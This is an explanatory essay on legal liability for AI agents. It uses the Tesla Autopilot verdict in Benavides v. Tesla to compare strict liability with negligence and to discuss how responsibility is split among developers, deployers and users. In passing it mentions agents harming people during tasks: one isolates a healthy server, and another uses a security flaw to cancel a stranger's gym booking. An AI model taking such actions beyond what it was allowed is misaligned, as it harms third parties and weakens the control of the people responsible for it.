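In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided fault between an inattentive driver and the company that designed the driver-assistance system he was using. George McGee was reaching for a dropped phone in 2019 when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

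In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the victims, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

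Both sides in *Benavides* used McGee's distraction to support their case. According to the law firm WSHB, the victims' lawyers argued that drivers could switch Autopilot on in places it wasn't designed for, that it checked drivers' attention mainly through pressure on the steering wheel, and that Tesla's marketing made it seem safer than it was. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged only the driver, who looked more like a moral crumple zone. By the reasoning in *Benavides*, a company that sells an agent with unreadable approval prompts might have to share the blame for careless approvals.

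Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict against Tesla in February 2026. She rejected the company's argument, quoted by Electrek (2026), that the verdict "flies in the face of basic Florida tort law". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut Tesla's total from about $243 million to about $170 million.

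### Strict liability or negligence?

Lawyers disagree about whether companies should pay for all the harm their agents cause or only for harm caused by carelessness. The liability rule affects which safeguards a company buys and whether it uses an agent at all.

Suppose a company saves $50,000 a year by using an agent that would cause outsiders $90,000 of harm without safeguards. A well-known safeguard costs $20,000 and prevents $50,000 of that harm. Another costs $10,000 and prevents $15,000, but no court is likely to learn that it exists. Under a negligence rule, the company would buy only the well-known safeguard. It would keep $30,000, and outsiders would bear the remaining $40,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the harm itself. Even with both safeguards, it would pay $30,000 for the safeguards and $25,000 for the remaining harm. That is more than the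 agent saves, so the company would stop using it.

Strict liability gives the better result here because the agent does more harm than good even with both safeguards. But suppose faster service also benefits customers by $20,000 a year, and the company can't charge them for it. The agent would then give society a net benefit of $15,000, but strict liability would still lead the company to give it up. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers if they consider AI socially useful, but that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

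Gervais and Nay reply that carelessness will often be too hard to prove when a system is opaque and changes its behaviour. They suggest compulsory insurance, shared compensation funds, or making businesses pay for harm their activities cause. Anat Lior, another law professor quoted by Axios, thinks courts can sometimes find fault without looking inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The inference is weaker for the server agent, because isolating a healthy machine may have been a reasonable response to the data available to the agent.

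Negligence and strict liability also give companies different reasons to have a person review an AI agent's work. Under negligence, a company may hire a clerk to approve everything because the clerk makes it look careful, even if the clerk catches almost nothing. A court that knew to ask how many errors the clerk catches could correct this. Under strict liability, the clerk is worth paying only if the harm prevented would cost more than the review.

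### Who can best prevent the harm

One common principle is that whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost should pay for that harm. Lior says the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, while those that host or deploy their models may deserve a share when their own choices contribute to the harm. A developer can fix a fault once for thousands of customers, few of whom could find it themselves.

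The developer doesn't know the shop's returns policy or that an engineer installed a new backup program last week. The shop can write the policy into the agent's instructions, cap its payments and check a sample of its decisions. The shop would have less reason to take these precautions if only the developer had to pay, while making only the shop pay would give the developer less reason to fix faults that shops can't see. Gervais and Nay therefore want each party to be responsible for what it controls. Developers would be responsible for the training and design, deployers for the setting and safeguards, and users for how far they rely on the results.

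Users sometimes know best what they want. In the gym case, the man could have told his agent not to change other people's bookings. But users may be unable to predict that an agent will find a security flaw, and the gym controlled the software that let the agent cancel a stranger's place.

Contracts can move the cost of harm away from whoever could have prevented it. Baker Botts advises companies that buy AI tools to check who must cover claims and whether the supplier has limited its liability. A large bank can negotiate those terms, but a small shop usually has to accept them. The developer of a model that anyone can download may have no contract with the business that uses it and no way to update or withdraw the model. If that business can't pay, the victim may win in court and still get nothing. This risk is the best argument for the compulsory insurance and compensation funds that Gervais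 and Nay propose.
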